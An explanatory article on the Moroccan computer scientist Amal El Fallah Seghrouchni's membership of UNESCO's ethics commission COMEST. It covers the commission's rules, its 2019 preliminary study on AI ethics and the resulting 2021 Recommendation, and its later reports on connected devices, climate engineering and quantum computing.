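# Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni and COMEST, UNESCO's Commission on the Ethics of Science and Technology

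## How COMEST works and what post El Fallah Seghrouchni held

Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni is a Moroccan computer scientist who joined the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology in March 2020. The commission, usually called COMEST after its French name, is an advisory body of 18 independent experts. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, set it up in 1998. Its members write reports on the ethical problems that new technologies raise. Their best-known work on artificial intelligence, a preliminary study, came out in February 2019, a year before she joined.

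Her field is multi-agent systems, the branch of AI that studies how programs with their own information and goals coordinate, bargain or compete. She earned her doctorate at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris and became a professor at Sorbonne University, where she led the multi-agent team of the computer science laboratory LIP6 from 2006 to 2021, according to *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a biography from the Dutch research institute HCSS. Abu Dhabi University's *H.E. Mrs. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni* credits her with more than 200 publications and 35 supervised doctorates, and with chairing AAMAS, the main conference in her field, in 2020 and 2025. She went on to head AI Movement, a Moroccan AI centre at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University that works under UNESCO's auspices. On 23 October 2024 she became Morocco's minister delegate for digital transition and administrative reform.

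She has since left that office. She was still a minister on 3 September 2026, when she collected a prize in Paris for her work on AI and digital sovereignty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Africa Next Awards 2026* (2026). A new government under Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri took office the following month, and the Moroccan news site Hespress' *وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) dates the appointment of its members to 16 October. On 19 October, at a ceremony in Rabat, El Fallah Seghrouchni handed the ministry to Ahmed Rahhou, whose title now includes artificial intelligence, according to Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). She was a minister for almost exactly two years, all during her second term on COMEST.

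### The rules of the commission

UNESCO's Executive Board adopted the commission's founding text on 7 May 1998. Under the *Statutes of the COMEST* (1998), the commission advises UNESCO on its programme in the ethics of science and technology. It also serves as a forum for exchanging ideas, looks out for "the early signs of risk situations", advises decision-makers on them, and promotes dialogue between scientists, decision-makers and the public. The statutes give it no power to regulate, inspect or hear complaints.

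The Director-General, who runs UNESCO, appoints the 18 members after consulting the academies of science and the member states' National Commissions. Countries deal with UNESCO through their National Commissions, so governments have some say in who is appointed. Members serve "in a personal capacity", as experts, not as representatives of their countries. A term lasts four years, and the Director-General can renew it once. Half the seats are supposed to turn over every two years.

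Besides the 18, the statutes list eleven ex officio participants, who are invited because of another post they hold. They include the presidents of UNESCO's five intergovernmental science programmes and of its bioethics committees, and the heads of outside bodies such as the Pugwash Conference, a network of scientists concerned with arms control. Member states may attend meetings as observers.

At each ordinary session, which the Director-General convenes once every two years, COMEST's members elect a president (later documents say chairperson), two vice-presidents and a rapporteur, who is responsible for reporting on the work. These four officers form the Bureau and serve until the next ordinary session. The only officer not elected was the first president, whom the Director-General appointed.

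The Director-General nonetheless controls much of how COMEST runs. Besides appointing the members, he or she draws up the agenda after consulting the president, approves the rules of procedure and provides the secretariat. Money for running costs is allocated by the General Conference, the assembly of UNESCO's member states, or comes from extra donations by states. UNESCO pays members' travel and subsistence, and the statutes mention no salary. So COMEST is independent mainly in the opinions its members can express, since they do not control its budget, its calendar or who joins.

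### How a report comes about

The chemist Leiv Sydnes writes in the 2021 article *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders* that commission members, other UNESCO bodies and international organisations all propose topics. COMEST has chosen topics including the precautionary principle, nanotechnology, water, energy and the teaching of ethics. Digital technologies took up much of its work from about 2017.

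Once the commission has settled on a topic, it forms a working group of its members. According to UNESCO's *Concept note of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), the commission set up the working group for its report on quantum computing at its 13th ordinary session in September 2023. The group met online several times in April and May 2024 to discuss the report's content and structure, and it held a private online hearing with outside experts. The statutes allow the commission to bring in specialists on particular subjects.

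The group then wrote a concept note, a short first statement of the report's questions and structure, for an extraordinary session in Paris from 16 to 20 September 2024. After a year, the group was still presenting an outline to the full commission. The note includes a warning that it does not necessarily represent COMEST's final opinion. This matters when quoting such papers, because a concept note records what a few members thought at one moment, before the commission as a whole has agreed to it.

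After the discussion, the working group writes a full draft, which outsiders may get to read. The draft report on climate engineering, dated 21 August 2023, was open for comment until 15 September, according to a mailing-list notice from Geoengineering News (2023), *Draft Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*. The commission's session opened in Paris on 18 September. That left one weekend to review the comments, which suggests that the consultation could correct errors and sharpen passages but could hardly change the report's direction.

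At the session, the full commission discusses and revises the text, then adopts it as a position of COMEST. Until then, the text is only the work of its drafters. An adopted report belongs to all 18 members, and a member's name on the list is not evidence that she wrote any particular passage.

### What legal force a report has

After each session, COMEST submits a report on its work and its recommendations to the Director-General, who passes the results to UNESCO's governing bodies and to the other bodies they concern. The statutes require nothing beyond this, although Sydnes describes the reports as going to the General Conference "for discussion and adoption". No government has to adopt, apply or answer a COMEST report. When member states want to commit themselves to something, they negotiate a separate text, as they did with the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence,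 which a different group drafted and which is not legally binding either.

A report can prompt other people to act. Sydnes describes one case, which began with the commission's first major assignment, a study of whether scientists should have a code of conduct. The commission advised that each discipline should write its own code through its own organisations, and that UNESCO should supply the ethical framework. For chemistry, that meant IUPAC, the international union of chemists, where a group had a draft ready by 2008. The union's leadership did not want a traditional code, so the group rewrote it as a "Living Code". That version also failed to get formal approval, and the group published it as a magazine article in 2011. Sydnes was a co-author of the article and a past president of IUPAC, so he had a stake in the outcome, but he does not make it sound better than it was.

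### Her terms, and who held the chair

Sorbonne University's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics* (2020) announced her appointment on 26 March 2020. The Moroccan state news agency, MAP, gave the term as 2020 to 2023 and said that the Director-General appoints members in their individual capacity. Hatim (2020), in *Morocco's Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Joins UNESCO Ethics Commission*, gave the same dates a week later.

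UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), a membership list of August 2024, lists El Fallah Seghrouchni as a member for 2020 to 2027. Those eight years make up two full terms, the most that the statutes allow, so the Director-General must have renewed her for 2024 to 2027. Her second term began about ten months before she became a minister.

These records make her a member of COMEST. They do not make her its chair. Other people held that post:

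| Period | Chair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | Peter-Paul Verbeek, Dutch philosopher of technology | His university's announcement and its research register |
| From late 2021 | Not identified | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem was rapporteur in 2022 |
| By about late 2023, and in January 2025 | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, South African philosopher | A biography and a lecture notice |
| 2026 | Not identified | No list of officers has come to light |

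Verbeek's dates are the most certain. The University of Twente announced that he had been a member of the commission for four years and would chair it for two. Its register, *UNESCO World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST)*, records the period as 2019 to 2021.

Ruttkamp-Bloem joined COMEST in the same year as El Fallah Seghrouchni and also chaired the Ad Hoc Expert Group, the separate body that drafted the Recommendation on AI. World Science Forum's *Professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*, a participant page for a 2022 conference, lists her as COMEST's rapporteur. A biography from HCSS describes her as its chairperson and as a member of the UN Secretary-General's "newly convened" AI advisory body. The Secretary-General convened that body in October 2023, a month after a COMEST ordinary session. Members elect their officers at these sessions, so she was probably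 elected chair there. UCT Summer School's *The Role of Ethics in Scientific Knowledge and Emergent Technology* still listed her as chair for a January 2025 lecture, which the organisers later cancelled.

El Fallah Seghrouchni is very unlikely to have been chair during the gap just after 2021. The Abu Dhabi biography, written once she was a minister, mentions conferences she chaired but describes her as a member of COMEST. There is less evidence for 2026. The commission's membership was changing that year, and the University of Ottawa announced in August that the law professor Chidi Oguamanam had joined for four years. El Fallah Seghrouchni is not among the eight members on the 2024 list whose terms ran out at the end of 2025, so her seat was not up for renewal, but that does not prove she still held it in 2026.

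### A minister on an independent commission

From October 2024 she was responsible for digital policy in one of the governments that COMEST is meant to advise. The commission's 1998 statutes require members to serve in a personal capacity but do not bar them from holding public office, and they list politics among the fields members may come from, along with science, engineering, law, philosophy, culture and religion. They set no procedure for suspending a member or declaring a conflict of interest, and a seat becomes vacant early only if the member resigns or dies. The Executive Board can amend the statutes, and the commission also writes rules of procedure, so a later or more detailed provision may exist.

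Politicians and officials have sat on COMEST before. UNESCO's *Members of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2014) lists Philippe Busquin, a former Belgian minister and former European Commissioner for research. Javier Juárez Mojica is a closer parallel because he held public office while on COMEST. He was a member from 2018 to 2025, and throughout his early years there he was also a commissioner of Mexico's telecommunications regulator. He became the regulator's acting chairman in March 2022 (IIC, *Javier Juárez Mojica*). On joining COMEST, he wrote a report to the regulator's board about his first session, which included an introductory workshop by UNESCO officials, and called himself an "honorary member" (Juárez Mojica 2018). He sent the board another report on the September 2023 session, citing the telecommunications law and signing as acting chairman (Juárez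 Mojica 2023).

He sat as an independent expert, then reported on it in his official role to the public regulator he was running. That was not improper, and telling his employer about a week in Paris was arguably the more transparent course, but it shows how hard the two roles are to separate in practice. It is harder still for a minister, because the regulator was formally autonomous from the Mexican government, while a minister is part of the government and has to defend its policy.

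Having a minister on COMEST has some advantages. Part of the commission's mandate is to advise decision-makers, and someone who runs a ministry knows which recommendations an administration could carry out. She would also be only one of 18 members. But the value of COMEST's advice rests largely on its members having no government line to protect, and a minister's membership is most problematic on the topics El Fallah Seghrouchni knows best. Hespress reported that at the handover in Rabat she listed a national AI roadmap among her ministry's achievements. A COMEST text on AI governance could bear directly on such a plan, unlike one on land use. Recusing herself from the commission's work on AI would have resolved most of the problem, though the statutes would not have required it.

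All of this assumes that she kept her seat, and the evidence on whether she did is poor. The last official list predates her appointment as minister by two months. The Abu Dhabi biography says that she "served as a member" of COMEST, which suggests she had left. But it uses the same verb for her work as an expert on a UNESCO education project, and people who write speaker biographies are not careful about tenses. The HCSS biography says that she "is a member", but this may well date from before she took office. Oguamanam's arrival doesn't show that she left, because a replacement for someone who resigns serves only the rest of that person's term, and he has a full four years. If she did stay on, she has been free of the conflict since 19 October 2026, and her term runs until the end of 2027.

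## The 2019 study on the ethics of AI and what it led to

COMEST's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is dated 26 February 2019. COMEST set up an Extended Working Group to write the study, which was meant to help UNESCO decide whether AI needed its own international text. The commission had reported on the ethics of robots in 2017. The new study was broader, since it also covered software that isn't part of a robot, such as programs that select news or advise judges.

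### The group's argument

The group did not settle on a single definition of AI. It described AI machines as potentially able to imitate or even exceed human cognitive abilities, such as sensing, using language, reasoning, solving problems and creating. It considered them different from earlier machines because they can learn and can perform mental tasks that only people used to do.

Peter-Paul Verbeek, who worked on the study and became COMEST's chair later that year, explained the idea behind it at a meeting in Geneva on 10 April 2019. According to the live transcript, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he called AI "a technology of the mind" and compared it to writing and the printing press. He said that writing changed how memory works, that the scientific revolution could not have happened without the press, and that AI would likewise change how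 people think, understand the world and make choices.

The comparison explains why an agency for education, science and culture should concern itself with AI. But writing and printing store and spread what people have already thought, while an AI system can produce a judgment that nobody has made before. This difference weakens the comparison and leads to the group's hardest questions.

The study went through UNESCO's fields one at a time. Schools would have to prepare pupils for a labour market where machines do more of the work, and teach them to question the output of algorithms. Engineers would need training in ethics. Scientists should introduce AI responsibly, with people checking any decision based on it. The group was concerned with creativity and diversity in culture, and with disinformation, freedom of expression and the quality of journalism in communication.

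The study then covered problems common to these fields. AI might help explain what drives conflicts, but according to the study it should never operate outside human control. Gender bias could enter through an algorithm's design, its training data or the way people use its results. The study also said African countries should draw on their own cultures and knowledge to build AI into their development policies. AI could help monitor the environment, but the damage done by making and running the machines had to be taken into account.

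Medical diagnosis, which Verbeek named first among the practices AI would affect, shows the problem of expertise most clearly. A doctor who reads a scan can say what she saw and why it worries her, and a colleague can disagree. A learning system may reach the same diagnosis from statistical patterns in thousands of earlier scans but give only a probability, without reasons. If it is right more often than she is, she has good reason to follow it, but she can't explain the result to her patient and may not notice when the system is wrong. Verbeek asked what counts as a good explanation in such cases, and what expertise means once algorithms develop forms of it too. The group's answer, human evaluation and control, depends heavily on systems being explainable, because it works only if the doctor has something to evaluate.

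Verbeek's other example was machine translation, which could help or harm small languages. People who can get any text translated have less need to switch to English, which helps small languages survive. But developers train translation systems on existing text, and small languages have little of it, so the translations are worse and speakers have a reason to use a bigger language. The group wanted a multilingual approach to AI, though that alone does not produce the missing text.

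The study proposed twelve principles for any future instrument:

| Principle | What the group asked for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | AI that meets international human rights standards |
| Inclusiveness | Avoiding bias and a new digital divide, and allowing for diversity |
| Flourishing | AI that improves the quality of life |
| Autonomy | Human control at all times |
| Explainability | Insight into how a system works |
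| Transparency | Openness about the data used for training |
| Awareness and literacy | A basic public understanding of AI |
| Responsibility | Attention to ethics by developers and companies |
| Accountability | A way to establish who answers for AI-driven decisions |
| Democracy | Development and use in line with democratic principles |
| Good governance | Regular government reports on AI in policing, intelligence and security |
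| Sustainability | Weighing benefits against the environmental cost of the whole production cycle |

Most of these are so general that hardly anyone would object to them. Good governance is the exception, because it calls for a particular body to do a specific thing, and an outsider could check whether that body had done it.

### Why a recommendation

The group found that no global instrument covered all the fields in which AI was raising ethical questions. Verbeek also gave a political reason for creating one. He said people often presented the debate as a contest between East and West, with companies owning everyone's data on one side and the state owning it on the other, and he wanted a framework that did not start from that choice.

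The study considered both a declaration and a recommendation, and favoured a recommendation. A declaration mainly proclaims principles. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) explains that a recommendation also invites states to apply them through legislation or other steps, and to report on what they have done, generally every four years. States do not have to ratify a recommendation as they would a treaty, so they can agree on it more quickly, which matters for a technology that changes this fast. However, the lack of ratification also means that a state can vote for the text and then ignore it.

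### Whether El Fallah Seghrouchni had a part in it

There is no evidence that El Fallah Seghrouchni worked on the 2019 study, and she was not yet a member of COMEST. She could still have contributed, because the commission may bring in outside specialists and an "extended" group leaves room for them. But there is no basis for crediting her with the study unless a list of the group's members turns up with her name on it.

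### From the study to the Recommendation

UNESCO's Executive Board welcomed the study in 2019, according to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), and it served as the technical basis for the debate at the General Conference that November. The conference then instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI within two years.

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed a separate Ad Hoc Expert Group of 24 people to draft the recommendation on AI ethics. The group elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem chair. Two of its other officers, Verbeek and the Korean philosopher Sang Wook Yi, had also worked on the study and carried its ideas into the draft.

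It is less clear whether El Fallah Seghrouchni belonged to the drafting group, since COMEST members did not automatically get a seat. UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, an account of the process, names nine of the group's 24 members, who were its officers and the coordinators of its internal teams. She is not among them, so she did not hold a leading post, but she may have been one of the other fifteen members.

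The experts worked online because of the pandemic and produced a first version in about six weeks. Consultations ran from June to August 2020 and included a public deliberation led by two Montreal research organisations, Mila and Algora Lab, with 611 participants from more than 54 countries, according to CIDOB's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* describes a joint contribution from UN bodies, including those concerned with labour, migration, children and human rights. The experts finished their revised draft on 7 September but continued as a group. Burger (2020), in *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, gave the group's term as 24 months, and the World Science Forum's 2022 page described Ruttkamp-Bloem as still working in it, by then on putting the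 Recommendation into practice.

Governments then took over the draft. Forty-eight member states sent written comments. Experts from 102 states met online for five days in April 2021 and got through only a very small part of the text, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). In June, delegates spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments.

States disagreed over parts of the draft Recommendation. Russia and Iran wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the other states kept it. Britain asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness came from and was told that its source was Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. Japan thought it unwise to rule out legal personality for AI systems, but there was a strong consensus against granting it. The General Conference adopted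 the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

### What changed between the two texts

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, cites COMEST's study by name when it sets out the implications of AI for education, science, culture and communication. Like the study, it avoids a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology. It also repeats the study's concern about small languages, and calls on states to examine how translation systems and voice assistants can bridge cultures and how they can speed the loss of endangered languages and dialects.

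The study had called for human control "at all times". The Recommendation lets people cede control to an AI system in limited contexts, provided that they make that decision themselves and that a person or legal entity remains responsible. As a rule, they should not leave life and death decisions to AI. This standard is weaker than the study's but more realistic, since much software is useful because nobody has to approve each step.

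The change on state surveillance is harder to judge. The study proposed regular government reports on policing, intelligence and security. The Recommendation replaces these with oversight bodies for sensitive uses such as law enforcement, and states that AI systems should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This wording sounds much tougher than a reporting requirement, but the Recommendation defines neither term, so a government could more easily deny that its cameras amount to mass surveillance than deny that it had failed to publish a report.

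COMEST had also held that Africa's specific challenges deserved separate attention, but the Recommendation refers instead to low- and middle-income countries, least developed countries, landlocked countries and small island states. This list covers more states but is less specific about each of them.

The Recommendation's largest addition is a set of practical tools, which the twelve principles of 2019 lacked. The first of its eleven policy areas is ethical impact assessment, in which a government or company works out, before and during a system's use, whom the system might harm and how to prevent it. UNESCO also committed to developing a readiness assessment to find out what laws, skills and institutions a country has for dealing with AI.

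### How the study has aged

The study was written before chatbots came into general use, and its picture of AI was out of date by 2026. It described as potential several abilities that people now use every day, above all conversation and reasoning in ordinary language. It also tended to assume a separate system for each task, such as one to advise a doctor and another to write a news report. A single general-purpose model now does both, and can carry out a long series of steps without human input. "Human control at all times" is harder to imagine for such a model than for a program that only gives advice.

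The study's treatment of safety is also thin. The introduction mentions Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but the group wrote little more about it. It concentrated on how AI affects learning, culture and public life, as one would expect from UNESCO. The Recommendation added little on safety, and its principle on safety and security is one paragraph long.

The concerns have lasted better. A doctor still needs reasons she can check, and schools have more cause than in 2019 to ask what pupils should learn to do without a machine. Much of industry still hasn't met the group's demand for openness about training data. A UNESCO study of companies found in 2026 that this transparency was uneven and that firms were sidelining environmental impacts, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The twelve principles covered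 both points.

### Whether a voluntary text changes anything

The obvious objection to the Recommendation is that its many demands are not binding. States apply it "on a voluntary basis", and no body can penalise one that does not. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out within days of the adoption that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance that the text rejects. Those countries could agree to the Recommendation without changing their behaviour, and they did agree to it.

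Defenders of the non-binding Recommendation can answer that a binding text would have been weaker, and the 2021 negotiations offer some support for this. Russia and Iran wanted to make a paragraph on open data subject to domestic law, but a large majority refused, partly because the Recommendation was not binding and each country's legislation would apply anyway. More states would probably have insisted on such exceptions in a treaty. UNESCO itself argues that recommendations work slowly, by influencing national laws and practices.

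There is evidence that governments are using UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, mostly to examine themselves. One example is UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), published in November, four years after the Recommendation was adopted. In a 2025 submission on AI in science, UNESCO said that states had used the readiness assessment to identify their difficulties. UNESCO also runs a network of experts who advise governments on policy when asked. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) lists the network among the UN's AI projects.

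Companies are a harder test because the Recommendation only offers them guidance. In the 2026 study, 31% of companies claimed to have AI training programmes, but only 12% offered structured training with comprehensive coverage. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*, the report concluded that the central problem had shifted from awareness to implementation.

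So the objection is partly right. The Recommendation has given governments and investors a common standard, which is more than most lists of principles achieve. But a country can commission a readiness report without changing its laws. A government withdrawing a surveillance system or rewriting a law because of the Recommendation would be better evidence of its effect, and the assessments of 2025 and 2026 contain no such case.

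### A second source of advice

UNESCO is no longer the only part of the UN system with independent experts on AI. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to publish an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the vote was 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

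The panel's members, like COMEST's, serve for three years in a personal capacity, but they assess evidence rather than give ethical advice. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Most of the others are technical specialists, and several work for companies such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. El Fallah Seghrouchni is not on the list. The question of independence that her ministry raised for COMEST has already come up for the panel. Ukraine abstained in the vote, citing a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated.

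## COMEST's reports on connected devices and quantum computing

After El Fallah Seghrouchni joined in March 2020, COMEST produced reports on three new technologies: the Internet of Things in 2021, climate engineering in 2023 and quantum computing in 2025. There is no public sign that it began another in 2026. No list of the members who drafted any of the three reports has been found, so her part in them is undocumented.

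### Connected devices

The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects that gather data and exchange it over a network. According to *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet of Things*, a 2021 review, such an object has a network connection, sensors, some computing power (which may include AI) and actuators, the parts that act on the physical world. One of the review's examples is a fork that detects its own movements to measure how fast its owner eats.

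COMEST adopted its report on connected devices, *The ethical implications of the Internet of Things (IoT)*, in September 2021. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, wrote the foreword. The report's library record has the subject headings data collection, algorithms and data protection, which indicate its scope but not its recommendations.

Consent is difficult because most connected devices have no screen on which to ask for it, and some record people who never bought them, such as neighbours filmed by a doorbell camera. Even an owner who has agreed to the terms of a connected fork, a bathroom scale and a watch has not knowingly agreed to what a company can learn by combining their data, which might include that the owner has an eating disorder. AI makes this worse because developers can't ask permission for inferences they don't foresee.

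Responsibility is hard to assign because several companies usually contribute to one device. If a heating system shuts down, the sensor maker, the developer of the latest software update and the network operator can blame one another. In its 2019 study on AI, COMEST asked for a way to establish who is responsible for AI-driven decisions. In a connected house, that would require these companies to share records.

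COMEST had started work on connected devices before El Fallah Seghrouchni joined. The 2019 study already built on that work, according to the abstract in a later republication, UNESCO's *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). As usual, a concept note, UNESCO's *COMEST concept note on ethical implications of the Internet of Things (IoT)*, came before the report. El Fallah Seghrouchni belonged to the commission that adopted the finished report, and there is no evidence of a larger role. She would have been an obvious person to consult, since the 2021 review describes devices that used to work separately and now cooperate, which is close to her field of multi-agent systems.

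### Climate engineering

Climate engineering means changing the climate deliberately, either by removing carbon dioxide from the air or by reflecting sunlight back into space. According to The Engineer's *UNESCO report warns of geoengineering risks*, UNESCO saw potential for military or geopolitical use and therefore a need for international governance. Ramos said that countries should not use these techniques in ways that undermine their Paris Agreement commitments. According to Down To Earth's *Must assess ethical, social and cultural risks of climate engineering*, COMEST's chair, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, presented the findings shortly before the COP28 climate summit of November 2023. Inés Camilloni, an Argentine climate scientist who joined COMEST in 2022, contributed to the report. In Science News' *A new UN report lays out an ethical framework for climate engineering*, she stressed that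 it included views from the Global South and said that ethics was new to her.

### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits. A qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of 0 and 1, until someone measures it and gets one or the other, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Qubits can also be entangled, which means nobody can fully describe one without describing the others. A full description of 300 entangled qubits can take 2^300 weights, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

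Measuring those 300 qubits, however, gives only 300 ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to make the weights of the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement, and researchers know how to do this only for certain problems. Sašo Dolenc, a Slovenian member of COMEST, published the sections he had proposed for the report as Kvarkadabra's *Ethics of Quantum Computing*. He compares a quantum computer to a reader who scans all the indexes of a library at once, which makes the computer sound too powerful. The best quantum search needs roughly a thousand steps to find one book among a million, while a reader checking them one by one needs half a million on average. Dolenc does warn that no everyday analogy is adequate, and he lists the belief that quantum computers can solve any problem quickly as a common misconception.

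Qubits are also fragile because heat and noise destroy their superposition. Many quantum computers therefore run close to absolute zero, and engineers spread the information of one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones to catch errors. In *Quantum Computing*, the UN's scientific advisers called the technology costly and largely unscalable, and said most of its applications were still theoretical.

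### Who worked on the quantum report

COMEST adopted the report on 17 September 2025, two years after it set up the working group (Kettemann, *Report of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge*, 2025). Outside experts had a better chance of changing this text than the one on climate engineering, because the group collected their written comments in February 2025, seven months before adoption. However, the group chose which experts to ask. The draft was confidential, according to *Mauritz Kop Consults UNESCO and OECD on Ethics and Quantum Technology Policy* (Innovation, Quantum-AI Technology & Law, 2025), a page on the website of one of those experts, a Stanford scholar of quantum law.

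Two members have a visible link to the drafting. Dolenc describes his sections as a proposal he developed through discussions within COMEST and outside comments. The other is Matthias Kettemann, a law professor whose Berlin research institute lists both the concept note and the report among his publications. According to UNESCO, he joined COMEST only in 2024, so he must have started after COMEST set up the group.

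El Fallah Seghrouchni could also have joined the group, at the beginning or later, but there is no record of it. She had been a minister for almost eleven months when COMEST adopted the report, and it is uncertain whether she still had her seat.

### Unequal access

In its July 2024 concept note, the working group warned of a "quantum divide", in which a few rich countries and companies would take most of the benefits. The gap is already wide. According to a separate UNESCO report, described in Digital Watch's *UNESCO report warns over global quantum research inequality*, more than 150 countries have no national quantum strategy, although public and private investment worldwide had reached $55.7 billion by mid-2025. Europe and North America also host seven times as many quantum events per country as Africa.

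According to Kop's summary, the group proposed treating quantum hardware, software and processes as global public goods. Economists use that term for things like street lighting, which nobody can be shut out of and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Free quantum software would come close to this, but the owner of a quantum computer decides who can use it, and while one team runs a simulation another has to wait. The proposal therefore amounts to a demand that owners share their machines, and somebody would have to pay for that or force them to do it.

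Dolenc's draft contains more modest measures, including access to quantum computers over the internet, open-source software and international collaborations like the Open Quantum Institute. Internet access lets a university run experiments without buying and cooling its own machine. The provider still controls the machine, though, and can raise its prices or cut a country off. Dolenc lists unfair access and conflicts between jurisdictions among the risks of such services.

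Openness also conflicts with safety. The working group was concerned about dual use, where the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful purposes. Dolenc's examples include espionage and the simulation of dangerous biological or chemical agents, and he wants strict oversight to prevent them. One option is to share software and teaching freely and screen only what people run on the most powerful machines. However, the companies and governments that own those machines would probably do the screening, which would leave power concentrated in the way the group wanted to avoid.

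### The threat to encryption

Much of the internet's security depends on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, a common method of encryption, the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes, and no published method recovers them fast enough on an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would recover them fast enough on a large enough quantum computer.

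Encryption in which both sides share a secret key is safer from quantum computers than public-key encryption. A quantum computer could only speed up the search through possible shared keys, from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64 for a 128-bit key, and doubling the key length restores the original margin. Wibmer (2025), in *A First Quantum Governance Reader*, summarises research that makes this distinction and concludes that public-key methods such as RSA need replacing.

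Dolenc considers machines that could break today's public-key encryption "likely many years away", but a spy can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a machine exists. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 25 years and needs 10 years to replace its encryption. The last records it protects with the old method must stay secret until 35 years from now. If a capable quantum computer arrives in 20 years, the hospital cannot protect all of its records, even if it starts replacing its encryption today.

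The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, encryption that runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve quickly either. The working group wanted governments and companies to prioritize it. Dolenc recommends a timely transition through research and common standards, and refers to the work of NIST, the American standards agency. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, three weeks after the concept note, so much of the technical solution was available before COMEST adopted its report.

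COMEST's working group also asked who takes part in writing the standards, and wanted the process to be transparent and open to many parties. A country needs specialists to take part, and a 2023 European roadmap, which Wibmer reproduces in part, describes the pool of experts on quantum standards as very limited. A country with no quantum programme will probably have to accept standards that others wrote. It will still need to replace the encryption in its banks and hospitals, so it may bear the costs of quantum computing without any of the benefits.

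### Criticism of the quantum report

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, thought it was good that UNESCO was acting early. But he said the 70-page report could, broadly, have been about the ethics of anything, and he found its explanation of the physics most useful. He quotes six values from the adopted text: fairness, accountability, inclusivity, transparency, sustainability and solidarity. Four of them were already among the twelve principles COMEST had proposed for AI in 2019, which supports his criticism.

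Dolenc's draft is open to the same criticism. He warns that quantum computing could displace workers through automation and make mass surveillance easier by processing more data, both familiar worries about AI. Yet he also says that quantum computers have no known advantage for many tasks and will not replace ordinary computers, so it is hard to see how they would take over much office work or search hours of camera footage. The more convincing surveillance risk is that a government could use them to read messages that encryption now protects.

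Other concerns do change with quantum computing. Schmidt, Artaud and colleagues (*Current and Future Directions for Responsible Quantum Technologies*, 2026) accept that their field shares its concerns with AI and nanotechnology, but argue that these take a particular form in quantum technology. Kettemann, a COMEST member, is one of the 25 authors and has therefore publicly conceded about half of what Downes said.

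Transparency is a good example of such a change. An engineer can stop an ordinary program and inspect its memory. With a quantum program, measuring the qubits halfway through destroys the superposition, and physics rules out copying an unknown quantum state to inspect the copy instead. The philosopher Luca Possati, one of the experts who advised COMEST, had written in 2023 about how this limits insight into the process, according to Wibmer. Sometimes checking the result is enough. Anyone can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them, but there may be no such check for a simulated molecule. The 2019 study's call for openness about training data would not help here, and a useful principle of transparency for quantum computing would have to say which results need independent confirmation.

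Some of the vagueness comes from the timing. Schmidt and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can steer a technology most easily while it is new, when there is little evidence of what it will do. The working group chose to act early because governments had been slow to regulate other digital technologies, so it had few actual harms to describe. Schmidt and colleagues would like a ranking of the risks of different applications and concrete design steps for the people who build the machines, which would make the report more specific to this technology.

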